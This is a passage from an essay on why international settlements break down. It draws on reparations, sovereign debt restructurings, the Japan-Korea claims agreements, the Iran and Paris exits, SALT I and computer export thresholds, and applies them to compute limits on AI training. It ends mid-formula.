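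Bulow and Rogoff's model cannot explain the 1923 occupation of the Ruhr. In the model, creditors threaten penalties but never use them, because both sides can foresee the harm a penalty would do and settle first. Bulow and Rogoff acknowledge that they assume full information and would need to relax this assumption to explain breakdowns. In 1923 neither France nor Germany knew how much the other would endure. French leaders suspected that Germany could pay and was refusing to, while German leaders thought they could outlast an occupation. Germany printed money to support striking workers in the Ruhr, which helped destroy its currency. France spent heavily on the occupation and collected some coal. Both then accepted terms they might have reached without it.

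The Dawes Plan eased Germany's annual reparations burden and came with a foreign loan of about 800 million gold marks. It also put a foreign official in Berlin who could stop the conversion of reparations into other currencies if this threatened the mark. Germany paid in full for five years, largely because American investors kept lending to it. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl argues that the protection for the mark encouraged this lending, since it implied that private lenders would be repaid before the Allied governments.

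By late 1928 conditions in Germany seemed good enough for a definite settlement, according to a document in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set. The six governments concerned declared that they wanted a "complete and final settlement" of reparations, and the Young Plan agreement from the Hague Conference (1930) repeats those words. The plan reduced the annual payments but weakened the safeguards. Germany could postpone part of each payment for up to two years, but it had to transfer the rest on time in foreign currency whatever the state of its economy.

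The final settlement held for seventeen months. It had been negotiated at the end of a boom, and in the Depression foreign lenders took their money out of Germany. *German Finance*, a United Press Association dispatch of August 1931, reports that they withdrew 2.9 billion marks in short-term credits in seven months, with 7.4 billion still outstanding. In June 1931 President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year pause in payments on all debts between governments. The United States received little in reparations, but its banks had lent a great deal to Germany, and the Allies used German money to repay their war debts to Washington. Under the resolution reproduced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Postponement of Intergovernmental Debts*, a country could have its payments postponed if it offered similar terms to the governments that owed it money. Congress declared at the same time that it opposed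 any reduction of the debts themselves.

Bulow and Rogoff also predict that outsiders who would suffer from a breakdown may end up contributing to the deal. Here, American taxpayers gave up a year of income, partly to protect American banks. In July 1932 the creditors met at Lausanne and reduced what Germany still owed to 3 billion marks in bonds, on the informal understanding that the United States would forgive some of their own debts to it. The United States did not, so the creditors never ratified the agreement, but Germany never resumed payment either. By most estimates, Germany had by then paid roughly 20 billion gold marks in cash and goods, about 15 percent of the total announced in 1921.

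Historians still disagree over whether Germany could have paid much more, partly because raising the money in marks did not supply the foreign currency that creditors wanted. The problem continued after reparations ended. In May 1934, when a conference of creditors granted Germany a six-month pause on its other foreign debts, both sides agreed that the obstacle was transferring the money abroad, not an inability to pay, according to the United Press Association's *Germany's Debts*. But Germany had begun to rearm, and its government chose how to spend its foreign currency. A treaty that excuses only debtors who cannot pay has to account for how a debtor's own choices affect what it can pay.

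### The London Debt Agreement of 1953

Creditors settled with West Germany on very different terms after the Second World War. The agreement of 27 February 1953 cut its pre-war and post-war foreign debts from about 30 billion Deutsche Marks to about 15 billion, a haircut (the share of a debt's value that creditors give up) of roughly half.

The creditors gave up money in several ways. Britain accepted £150 million as "a full and final discharge" of its claims for post-war aid, under a separate treaty (UK Foreign Office, 1959). Britain, France and the United States had the right to be paid before all other foreign creditors, but offered to relax this priority and reduce the amount owed if Germany reached a fair settlement of its pre-war debts. Their concessions left more for the private bondholders, who in turn accepted lower interest and later repayment. The *Agreement on German External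 Debts* (UK Foreign Office, 1959) sets out such terms for the Dawes and Young loans.

| | Dawes loan of 1924 | Young loan of 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Original interest rate | 7% | 5.5% |
| New rate, bonds issued in America | 5.5% | 5% |
| New rate, other bonds | 5% | 4.5% |
| First contributions to repay principal | 1958 | 1958 |
| New final date | 1969 | 1980 |

The agreement also recalculated the unpaid interest from the previous two decades at lower rates, without compounding. Interest payments on the bonds resumed in 1953, but the conference that drew up the terms recommended that Germany repay no principal in foreign currency for five years, with a few exceptions.

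The agreement left some of the hardest questions for later. Article 5 deferred government claims from the First World War until a general settlement, and claims from the Second until a final settlement of reparations. Germany would owe the unpaid interest that built up on the Dawes and Young loans after 1944 only once it was reunified. In 1951 letters reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Series (1959), the governments had described the whole plan as provisional and open to revision after reunification and a peace settlement. Article 25 of the final text was much narrower. It allowed a review on reunification only to make a few technical adjustments, such as extending the terms to debtors in the east.

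Deferring the interest worked as intended. After reunification in 1990, the German government issued twenty-year bonds for it and made the last payment, €69.9 million, on 3 October 2010. Deferring the war claims was less successful. Greek and Polish governments have since demanded compensation, while Germany considers the matter closed. The deferral protected the payment schedule by keeping out the most contested claims, at the expense of the people who held them.

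### Did payment depend on a trade surplus?

Popular accounts often say that West Germany had to pay only if it ran a trade surplus, and the Greek City Times calls this an important condition of the agreement. *The economic consequences of the 1953 London Debt Agreement* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2019) similarly says that the agreement linked payments to trade surpluses and limited them to a fixed share of exports.

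The provisions most likely to contain such a rule do not. Article 6 requires Germany to make its payments but does not mention exports or the trade balance, and the terms for the Dawes and Young loans set dates and percentages. Article 34 provides for consultations if Germany has difficulty paying. Participants must consider Germany's ability to transfer money, but the article does not change Germany's obligations, and no court or tribunal may hear a dispute over the article's meaning.

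The idea probably comes from the conference's report of 1952. In paragraph 21, the conference recognised the principle that Germany should be able to fund its payments from what it earned abroad on goods and services, without drawing on its reserves more than temporarily. It added that liberal trade policies and growing world trade would help, and recommended that everyone concerned take "due account" of this. Creditors who wanted their money therefore had reason to buy German goods, but a deficit gave Germany no right to stop paying.

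### What the debt relief achieved

Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the monthly reports of the German central bank to estimate the effects of the agreement. Social spending per person rose significantly relative to other kinds of government spending. Using a synthetic control, a weighted combination of comparison cases, they estimated that total spending would probably have been lower without relief. They also compared trade with different currency areas, and the results suggested that the agreement helped Germany build up the dollar reserves it needed to make its currency fully convertible. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that yields on long-term German debt dropped substantially when talks began in 1951 and stayed low after ratification.

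These results make it plausible that debt relief helped the recovery, but they do not show how much. West Germany had reformed its currency in 1948 and joined a European payments system in 1950, so it was already recovering when the relief came. The fall in yields may reflect those changes as well as the prospect of a settlement.

Growth in turn made the debt easier to pay. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues note that Germany never needed the renegotiation provisions, and that critics in 1953 had doubted whether its surpluses would last. The agreement therefore never faced a shock like that of 1931. Its lower payments would have given it a better chance of surviving one than the Young Plan had, but it succeeded partly through luck.

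### How often one restructuring leads to another

Germany's experience in the 1920s was extreme, but many debtors need more than one restructuring to resolve a default. In *Sovereign Haircuts* (2024), Graf von Luckner, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch collected 327 restructurings of debt to private foreign creditors since 1815, spread across 205 defaults, or about 1.6 per default. The average haircut was around 45 percent, and repeated restructurings have become more common. The paper also adds up creditors' losses within each default, a measure it calls the "Bulow-Rogoff haircut". On this measure, longer crises cost creditors more, and interim restructurings gave debtors little relief.

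The type of relief also seems to matter. In *Sovereign Debt Relief and Its Aftermath*, Reinhart and Trebesch (2016) studied debts between governments in the 1920s and 1930s and debts to private creditors from 1978 to 2010. Debtors' growth and credit ratings improved after creditors wrote off part of the debt, but generally not after creditors extended repayment periods or lowered interest rates. The study omits the London agreement, as Galofré-Vilà and his co-authors note in a VoxEU column. That agreement combined write-offs with these softer kinds of relief.

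Both findings are consistent with the idea that small concessions leave the debtor owing more than it can or will pay, so the parties soon have to renegotiate. However, creditors may grant large write-offs mainly to governments that have already reformed, which would make the write-offs look more effective than they are. The countries in the worst trouble may also need several deals however generous the first one is. Neither study directly tests whether a deeper cut makes a settlement last longer.

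### Ukraine's payments linked to growth

An obvious remedy is to let payments rise and fall with the debtor's income. The London Schedule did this in part by setting some of the payment as a share of exports. Bulow and Rogoff doubted that such terms would work in general, because a debtor can distort its own statistics and a creditor would struggle to prove the distortion in court. Ukraine had a different problem with such terms.

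In 2015 Ukraine's private creditors wrote off 20 percent of the principal on about $18 billion of debt. In return they received warrants, securities that would pay out for years in which the economy grew by more than 3 percent. Ukraine would owe 15 percent of the value of growth between 3 and 4 percent, and 40 percent of the value of growth above 4 percent, payable two years later.

Russia's full-scale invasion cut Ukraine's output by almost 29 percent in 2022. Output grew by about 5 percent the next year but was still roughly a quarter below its pre-war level. The formula for payments on the warrants compared each year's output only with the year before, so this partial recovery triggered a payment of more than $600 million, due in 2025. The contract exempted Ukraine from paying if its economy was below a minimum size, but the minimum, about $125 billion, was too low to help. Talks with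 the warrant holders failed in April 2025, and Ukraine did not pay in June. In December the holders agreed to exchange the warrants for ordinary bonds.

The drafters had measured the change in output without considering its starting level, so a term that should have matched payments to Ukraine's means required the most when Ukraine could least afford to pay. This happened without anyone falsifying statistics. A formula tied to the previous peak in output would have avoided this dispute, though it might have failed in some other unforeseen case.

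### What an AI limit costs, and who receives it

The burden of a limit on AI can also grow. A government that keeps to a compute threshold gives up whatever the forbidden models would have contributed to medicine, industry or defence. That loss is small if those models would have been only slightly better than the permitted ones. But if researchers later conclude that a larger model could cure a common disease, the government gives up far more by keeping to the same threshold, and the agreement may no longer be self-enforcing.

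AI limits differ from debts because nobody collects the benefits a country gives up when it declines to train a model, whereas Germany's creditors received the billion marks it paid. The other parties gain some safety and bear a similar burden themselves. A creditor can grant relief by accepting half a payment, but the parties to an AI limit can reduce the burden only by allowing more AI, which also reduces the protection they signed up for.

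An AI limit also has no creditor with a financial interest in holding the others to the terms. France resisted every reduction in reparations because it wanted the money. Under an AI limit, all the governments could come to find the burden excessive at about the same time, and they might agree to drop the limit even though the danger was as great as ever. A debtor can claim that it is unable to pay, but any state can refrain from training a model, so a dispute over the burden would be only about willingness.

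If the leading country won its rival's consent by promising a share of its income from AI, the rival would become a creditor, owed payments for as long as the limit lasted. That income could rise or fall sharply, the two governments could disagree about how to measure it, and the leading country would have a debtor's usual reasons to ask for better terms.

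## When a final settlement is not accepted at home

Even when a government is able and willing to keep an agreement, its courts, its citizens or the next government may reject it. Japan and South Korea declared disputes over Japan's colonial rule permanently settled in 1965 and again in 2015, but the disputes reopened both times.

### The claims agreement of 1965

Japan ruled Korea from 1910 to 1945, and during the Second World War it made hundreds of thousands of Koreans work in its mines and factories. When the two governments established diplomatic relations in June 1965, Japan agreed to give South Korea $300 million in goods and services and to lend it another $200 million. In return, the governments declared in an agreement that all claims between the two states and their nationals were "settled completely and finally". Disputes about the agreement's meaning would go to diplomats and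 then to arbitrators.

South Korea's ruler, Park Chung-hee, had imposed martial law in Seoul the year before to stop protests against the talks. The National Assembly approved the agreement while the opposition stayed away. Park's government spent most of the money on industry, including a steelworks at Pohang. In the 1970s the government paid 300,000 won each to the families of about 8,500 conscripted Koreans who had died, but it did not compensate those who had come home alive.

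Former workers sued in Japan and lost, then sued in South Korea. On 30 October 2018 the Korean Supreme Court ordered a Japanese steelmaker to pay four of them 100 million won (about $88,000) each. Only one of the four was still living. A month later the court also ruled against Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Japan called the rulings a breach of the 1965 agreement and asked for arbitration, which South Korea declined. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, though it denied that this was retaliation.

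### What a state can sign away

A government that settles its citizens' claims may give up only diplomatic protection, its own right to pursue those claims against the other state. Or it may go further and bar the citizens from suing, or cancel their claims altogether. States have long done all of these things. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the United States Supreme Court let the president end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The harder question in the Korean cases was how much the governments had waived in the 1965 text.

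The Korean justices disagreed about this. The majority held that the workers wanted damages for suffering under an unlawful occupation, while the 1965 negotiators had dealt with ordinary debts and property. Japan had never admitted that its rule was unlawful, so it was unlikely to have paid for the consequences. Three other justices thought the agreement did cover the workers' claims but that South Korea had given up only diplomatic protection. Two dissenters thought it barred the lawsuits. Japan's position has been inconsistent. In 1991 a Foreign Ministry official told the Japanese parliament that the agreement had not extinguished individuals' claims under domestic law, but Japan now says that no court may enforce them.

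The dissenters had a good case. The text covers the claims of nationals as well as states, and Korean negotiators had asked for money for conscripted workers. In 2005 a Korean government committee concluded that the $300 million had accounted for those workers. But even a waiver that clearly covered the workers' claims would not have answered their political complaint that a military government had taken money in their name and spent it on something else.

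### The "comfort women" agreement of 2015

The second settlement concerned the "comfort women", whom Japan's wartime military held in brothels. On 28 December 2015 the Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers announced that Japan's prime minister apologised and that Japan would pay 1 billion yen, about $8 million, into a Korean foundation for the survivors. They said the matter would be resolved "finally and irreversibly" if Japan kept its commitments. The ministers signed no text, and neither parliament voted.

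Of the 47 registered survivors alive at the time, 34 accepted payments from the foundation. Others objected that nobody had consulted them. Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017, appointed a task force to review the agreement. In December 2017, it reported that the previous government had not adequately sought the survivors' views and had kept parts of the understanding secret. It also found that the Korean side was the first to ask for irreversibility, to stop later Japanese leaders from retracting the apology. In the final wording, irreversibility applied to the whole settlement, so it constrained South Korea as well.

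Moon's government did not ask to renegotiate, but it said the agreement could not truly resolve the issue and closed the foundation. In 2019 the Korean Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge by survivors because the agreement was only political and did not affect their legal rights. The governments had promised that the settlement would be irreversible but had not made it legally binding. Consulting survivors might not have led them all to agree, since most took the money and some never would have, but it would have shown the negotiators how much opposition to expect.

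In March 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol tried to end the dispute over forced labour by having a Korean foundation use donations from Korean companies to pay the fifteen plaintiffs who had won their cases. POSCO, the steelmaker that Park had built with money from the 1965 settlement, was an early donor. Some plaintiffs refused at first because the Japanese companies paid nothing, but most eventually accepted. Korean courts have since ruled for dozens more plaintiffs.

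Lee Jae-myung had attacked Yoon's plan while in opposition. In August 2025, two months after becoming president, he said overturning his predecessors' agreements with Japan would be undesirable, and he was still holding summits with Japanese leaders in early 2026. Both settlements have survived a president who disliked them, probably because good relations with Japan mattered more to him. They could reopen if a later president has different priorities.

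### The Iran nuclear deal and its legal form

The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme was also an unratified political commitment. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, including a fifteen-year ban on enriching uranium beyond 3.67 percent, and the United States, five other powers and the European Union lifted sanctions in return. The Obama administration did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds majority it had no hope of winning. Congress gave itself a right of review instead, and 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution rejecting the deal, two fewer than they needed. Before the negotiations finished, 47 senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke any such agreement.

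President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, began to exceed them in mid-2019, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It had about 440 kilograms of this material when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

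Part of the deal outlasted the American exit, because the Security Council resolution that endorsed it let any participant restore the earlier United Nations sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China consider the move invalid, so governments disagree about which sanctions are in force. On 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire, Iran declared that the nuclear limits had ended as well.

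The United States never ratified the Iran deal, but ratification would not have taken away the president's power to leave it. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and later presidents withdrew from both without another Senate vote. A successful vote on the Iran deal would have been evidence of broad support, which might have made leaving politically harder.

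### Leaving the Paris Agreement twice

The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. American negotiators had made sure it would not need the Senate's consent, partly by insisting that rich countries "should" rather than "shall" adopt economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. Obama joined by executive action in 2016. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

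The Paris Agreement survived because the other parties stayed in both times the United States withdrew, but they could no longer rely on American promises beyond a single presidential term. Ratification seems to offer limited protection here too. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from the agreement's parent treaty, the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition.

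### Whether American treaties last longer

A few famous exits do not show whether treaties approved by the Senate usually last longer than executive agreements, the other kind of binding agreement an American president can make. Most executive agreements rest on authority Congress has already granted by statute. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared the two kinds using 7,966 agreements listed from 1982 to 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the government's official list. About 5 percent were treaties.

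Nyarko used a survival model, which estimates the risk that an agreement still in force will end in the next period. This risk was much lower for treaties than for executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of ending within the period studied is 14 percent if it is a treaty and 40 percent if it is an executive agreement. Nyarko also gives figures of 15 and 50 percent, but these appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so hazards of 0.15 and 0.50 mean probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.39.

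Nyarko's explanation is that a president who makes the effort to win two-thirds of the Senate shows other states that the commitment is serious. If so, treaties should have the greatest advantage when the president has the least support in the Senate. Nyarko's estimates imply that treaties had a 73 percent lower risk of ending when that support was weak and a 69 percent lower risk when it was strong. The difference fits the explanation but is small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

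The legal scholar Edward Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (2019), replied that how long an agreement lasts is a poor measure of its reliability. *Treaties in Force* does not record whether an agreement ended because the United States withdrew, the other party withdrew, or both replaced it with a better one. It also lists agreements that everybody ignores. Swaine suspects that senators and presidents choose the treaty form for agreements with large expected benefits or costs, which may last longer whatever their form. He also doubts that foreign governments insist on Senate approval as often as the signalling theory implies, since the Senate, not the Soviet Union, demanded that SALT II be a treaty.

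In another reply, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos points out that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Between the mid-1950s and 1967, the United States made four agreements to supply farm products to Taiwan, each with new quantities. Nyarko's method would count the end of any such agreement as a failure, even if the cooperation continued. In Koremenos's sample of 76 agreements involving the United States, executive agreements were much more likely to have a fixed term.

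Nyarko's pattern still holds despite these objections, but they make the causal claim doubtful. Controlling for an agreement's broad subject does not distinguish a minor technical arrangement from a major bargain in the same field. The evidence is also thinnest on defence, the field most relevant to limits on dangerous technology, because only 1 percent of the defence agreements in the data were treaties.

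### Agreements that nobody fought over

In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Jide Nzelibe (2018) argues that treaties that pass easily are less safe than those that face a domestic fight. This conflicts with the view that a large Senate majority shows commitment. A treaty that passes without a fight has no organised group that has already beaten its opponents and wants to protect what it won. A fight drives off half-hearted supporters, gives the rest practice in working together, and reveals which side is stronger. Supporters are also easier to organise when a few industries stand to gain a lot than when everybody gains a little.

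Nzelibe mainly compares trade agreements with investment treaties. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) passed the House of Representatives by 234 to 200 in 1993, despite American unions' biggest lobbying campaign since the 1930s. The early American investment treaties, which let foreign investors take host governments to arbitration, passed the Senate unanimously while unions and large companies took little notice. Nobody could tell then which groups would later lose a case. Once arbitrators began ruling against governments, the losers organised, and several countries left their treaties or rewrote them. Governments that lost trade cases usually stayed in the trade system.

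Nzelibe's third case is the International Criminal Court. When Kenya's parliament debated joining, nobody seems to have worried that the court might prosecute Kenyans. After the court had pursued mostly Africans, several African governments threatened to leave.

Events since the article appeared have been mixed for this argument. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear cases. Trump also forced Canada and Mexico to renegotiate NAFTA. But when he considered leaving it altogether in 2017, farm groups and exporters lobbied hard against withdrawal, much as Nzelibe would predict. Fewer members have left the International Criminal Court than the threats suggested. Burundi left in 2017, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in 2025 that they would follow, but Gambia and South Africa cancelled their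 withdrawals and most African members have stayed.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that trade agreements and investment treaties also differ in ways unrelated to their origins. The United States can raise tariffs if a trading partner cheats, but its constitution forbids it from seizing Bolivian property if Bolivia seizes American property. Nzelibe discusses this difference at length and treats it as part of the argument, but the ability to retaliate could explain why trade agreements are resilient even if their adoption had been entirely peaceful.

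Selection bias is a problem here too, as it was for Downs and colleagues. Strong opposition stops many agreements from taking effect, so those that survive it look durable. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, met fierce opposition in the United States, and Trump withdrew from it in January 2017, before Congress had voted. Nzelibe attributes its failure partly to the earlier, uncontested investment treaties, but admits that this is speculative. The argument is hard to refute because it can count both easy adoption and fierce opposition as signs of too little earlier conflict.

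The Korean and Iranian agreements suggest a narrower version of this claim. Whether an agreement lasts seems to depend less on whether there was a fight over it at home than on whether an organised group gains from keeping it. Park's government silenced the opponents of the 1965 agreement without persuading them or paying them off, and they returned once South Korea became a democracy. The Iran deal survived a bitter fight in Congress, but few American companies had a stake in it because most American restrictions on trade with Iran stayed in place.

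### Who would defend a limit on AI

Two leaders can reach an understanding on AI, as Trump and Xi Jinping did in 2026, without asking either country's legislature, and a successor can drop it just as easily. A compute threshold restricts private companies, so an American president would probably need a statute to impose one for long. A statute is harder to undo than a leader's promise, since repealing it takes another act of Congress, but a later president could still enforce it half-heartedly.

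A limit would also impose its costs on a few developers and their investors, who can organise easily, while spreading its benefit, a lower risk of disaster, across everyone. Nzelibe considers this distribution the most fragile. Finke expects companies with a stake in advanced AI to try hard to meet any relaxation condition (an agreed test for loosening the limit), whether or not the danger it was meant to measure had passed. If the agreement had an expiry date, lobbyists would know when to concentrate their efforts.

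Some companies might defend the limit. Smaller developers would benefit from a cap on training runs because it stops the richest developer from outspending them, and companies that sold monitoring equipment would lose business if the cap ended. Finke notes that such interests could also keep a limit in place after it had stopped being useful. Whether supporters or opponents are stronger probably depends on where the cap is set, since fewer companies would oppose a threshold that only one can reach than one that stops ten.

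Opponents of a limit could help to enforce it. Nzelibe observes that in trade disputes, industries that want protection welcome higher tariffs on a country that has cheated, which makes the threat of retaliation credible. Developers would likewise press their government to let them resume large training runs if a rival state broke the cap. Unlike a tariff, though, resuming those runs would add to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. Developers would also benefit from a false accusation, so they would have reason to present weak evidence of cheating as proof.

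Nzelibe's remedy for easy agreements is to win over likely opponents with escape clauses that exempt particular groups or states. An AI agreement might permit larger training runs for medical research, which would give hospitals and drug companies a reason to support the agreement. But each exemption would need its own inspectors, because a model trained to design medicines may also be able to do many other things.

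## When technology moves past the limit

An agreement can become ineffective even while every party complies with it. What negotiators fear is usually hard to define or inspect, so they tend to limit something countable in its place, such as ships, missile launchers or arithmetic operations. The parties then put their effort into whatever the treaty doesn't count, as the naval powers did with cruisers after 1922, or they make each counted unit more powerful. After some years the count is a poor guide to the danger, and a party that relied on it has reason to want new terms.

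### Launchers and warheads under SALT I

The SALT I Interim Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972, was meant to last five years. It limited missile launchers (underground silos and submarine launch tubes), which satellites could count. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it allowed the United States 1,054 silos and up to 710 submarine tubes, and the Soviet Union 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

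According to FAS's *SALT 1*, the United States had not increased its number of strategic missiles since 1967, but it was fitting them with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The first American missiles with MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The American figures below come from the NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, and the Soviet figures come from *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997).

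| End of year | American warheads for land- and submarine-based missiles | Soviet strategic warheads, including bombers' weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 5,548 | 2,036 |
| 1972 | 7,320 | 2,550 |
| 1975 | 8,837 | 3,565 |
| 1980 | 8,165 | 7,488 |

The number of American missile warheads rose by 59 percent between 1969 and 1975, while the number of launchers barely changed. Soviet warheads nearly tripled between 1972 and 1980. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the American count covers the stockpile and the Soviet count is based on the assumption that most missiles carried as many warheads as they could. The Pentagon's figures for Soviet warheads were lower but rose just as steeply, from 5,000 at the start of 1979 to 7,000 two years later.

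The Soviet Union had more to gain from MIRVs in the long run because its missiles were larger. At full deployment it had 308 SS-18s, whose later versions carried up to ten warheads each, and 360 SS-19s, which carried up to six. Together these missiles could carry 5,240 warheads, about twice as many as the Soviet strategic arsenal had in 1972.

MIRVs also meant that an attacker could destroy an opponent's silos with far fewer missiles. If an attacker needed two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, destroying all 1,054 American silos would take 2,108 missiles with one warhead each, more than the Soviet limit of 1,618 silos allowed. With ten warheads each, 211 missiles would be enough. According to a US Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In *The Window of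 Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig disputes that the Soviet Union ever had this ability in practice, but he agrees that MIRVs, which SALT I did not constrain, made the large increase in warheads possible. American fears may have been exaggerated, but limiting the number of launchers could not ease them.

### Why the negotiators left warheads uncounted

The omission was deliberate. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that both governments wanted to keep their freedom of action. The difficulty of verification was a weak excuse, because each side could have monitored a ban on flight tests without inspectors on the other's soil, as an official American advisory committee had reported. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary at the time, later described MIRVs as a relatively cheap way to modernise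 the missile force while Congress was hostile to defence spending.

American officials also thought they were getting the better deal. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of briefing notes from that May, recommends the agreement because it interrupts Soviet programmes and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)". Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that the United States wrongly believed the ceiling might break the momentum of Soviet missile advances.

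On 3 December 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side, said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" (*MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Krepon finds this disingenuous, since every important participant knew that warhead numbers would soar. *Diverting the Arms Race* attributes the mistake to Nixon and Kissinger misjudging how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. Both accounts can be right, because officials could have known that warhead numbers would soar and still expected their lead to last longer than it did.

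A state that leads in a technology the agreement does not limit will usually prefer to keep it out of the agreement. In AI, a country with better algorithms but fewer chips than its rival would have the same reason to favour a limit on computation alone.

Later agreements gradually moved towards counting the weapons themselves. At Vladivostok in 1974, the two sides provisionally agreed to limit each other to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs, and SALT II in 1979 also limited the number of warheads on each type of missile. START put a ceiling on warheads in 1991, nineteen years after SALT I, using agreed rules for how many each missile counted as carrying. In the meantime, critics of SALT I complained mainly that it allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. According to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, they overlooked the large American lead in warheads.

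### Export thresholds for fast computers

During and after the Cold War, the United States required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. These were national rules, loosely coordinated with allies, and nobody meant them as a final settlement, but they show what happened to a numerical limit on computing over many years.

The rules measured computer speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. American regulators defined a supercomputer as a machine of 195 MTOPS or more in the early 1990s and raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers. The limits for the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, were the most disputed.

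| Change announced | Limit for military buyers in the third tier | Limit for civilian buyers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7,000 MTOPS | Slower machines were too widely available to control |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 | New processors would put ordinary business computers over the limit |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | The same |
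| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Faster processors, and buyers' ability to link small machines |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Expected mass sales of faster multiprocessor servers |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops | MTOPS no longer singled out the most capable computers |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling roughly once a year. The danger had not fallen nearly as much. A fast computer was as useful for simulating a warhead in 2002 as in 1996, but by 2002 any good server could do the work.

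The reasoning behind the 1995 change came largely from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. The study argued that a threshold has a floor, which is the speed of computers so common that no government can stop a determined buyer from getting one. A threshold below that floor burdens exporters without denying anyone a computer. The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected in 1998 that the study had little evidence about which computers were uncontrollable, and that officials had not properly assessed what foreign armed forces would do with the extra speed. The objection was sound, but a better assessment would not have made common computers easier to control.

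Clusters caused a different problem because a buyer could legally import many small computers and link them with ordinary network equipment. The resulting machine could be well above the threshold, even though nobody had exported a machine that powerful. By 2000, both the White House and the General Accounting Office were saying that controls based on MTOPS were becoming ineffective.

The unit adopted in 2006, adjusted peak performance, was an attempt to identify machines built for demanding scientific work. It is

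APP = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ,

where R is how many trillion high-precision (64-bit) calculations a processor can perform per second, and w is 0.9 for a vector processor, the specialised kind used in some supercomputers, and 0.3 for any other. A machine with vector processors therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second, while one built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion.

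Regulators kept raising the limit even with the better unit, to 8 weighted teraflops in 2014, 29 in 2018, and later 70. The unit also counted only high-precision arithmetic, which became a weakness because AI developers mostly train models with low-precision arithmetic. When the United States wanted to restrict AI chips in 2022, it had to write a separate rule that used other measures.

### The compute thresholds now in law

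The thresholds in today's AI laws trigger duties rather than bans. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. California's law of September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use 10^26 FLOP to identify the developers that must publish safety plans and report incidents.

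When European negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, probably only one or two models were above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had identified more than 30. Only a few of these, including xAI's Grok 3, seemed to have passed 10^26. Both totals have grown since, but developers seldom publish their training computation, so any current count is an estimate. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

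As the number of affected models grows, companies will press governments to raise the threshold, just as computer exporters did. But improving algorithms are a reason to lower it. Export officials faced less of this second pressure because their unit measured the machine and didn't account for better software. A government that raises an AI threshold to spare ordinary products from regulation could also exempt the models it wanted to catch.

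### How fast a threshold erodes

Suppose that a capability takes L operations to train on the day an agreement is signed, and that algorithmic efficiency multiplies by g each year. After one year the capability takes L/g operations, after two years L/g², and after t years

L/g^t.

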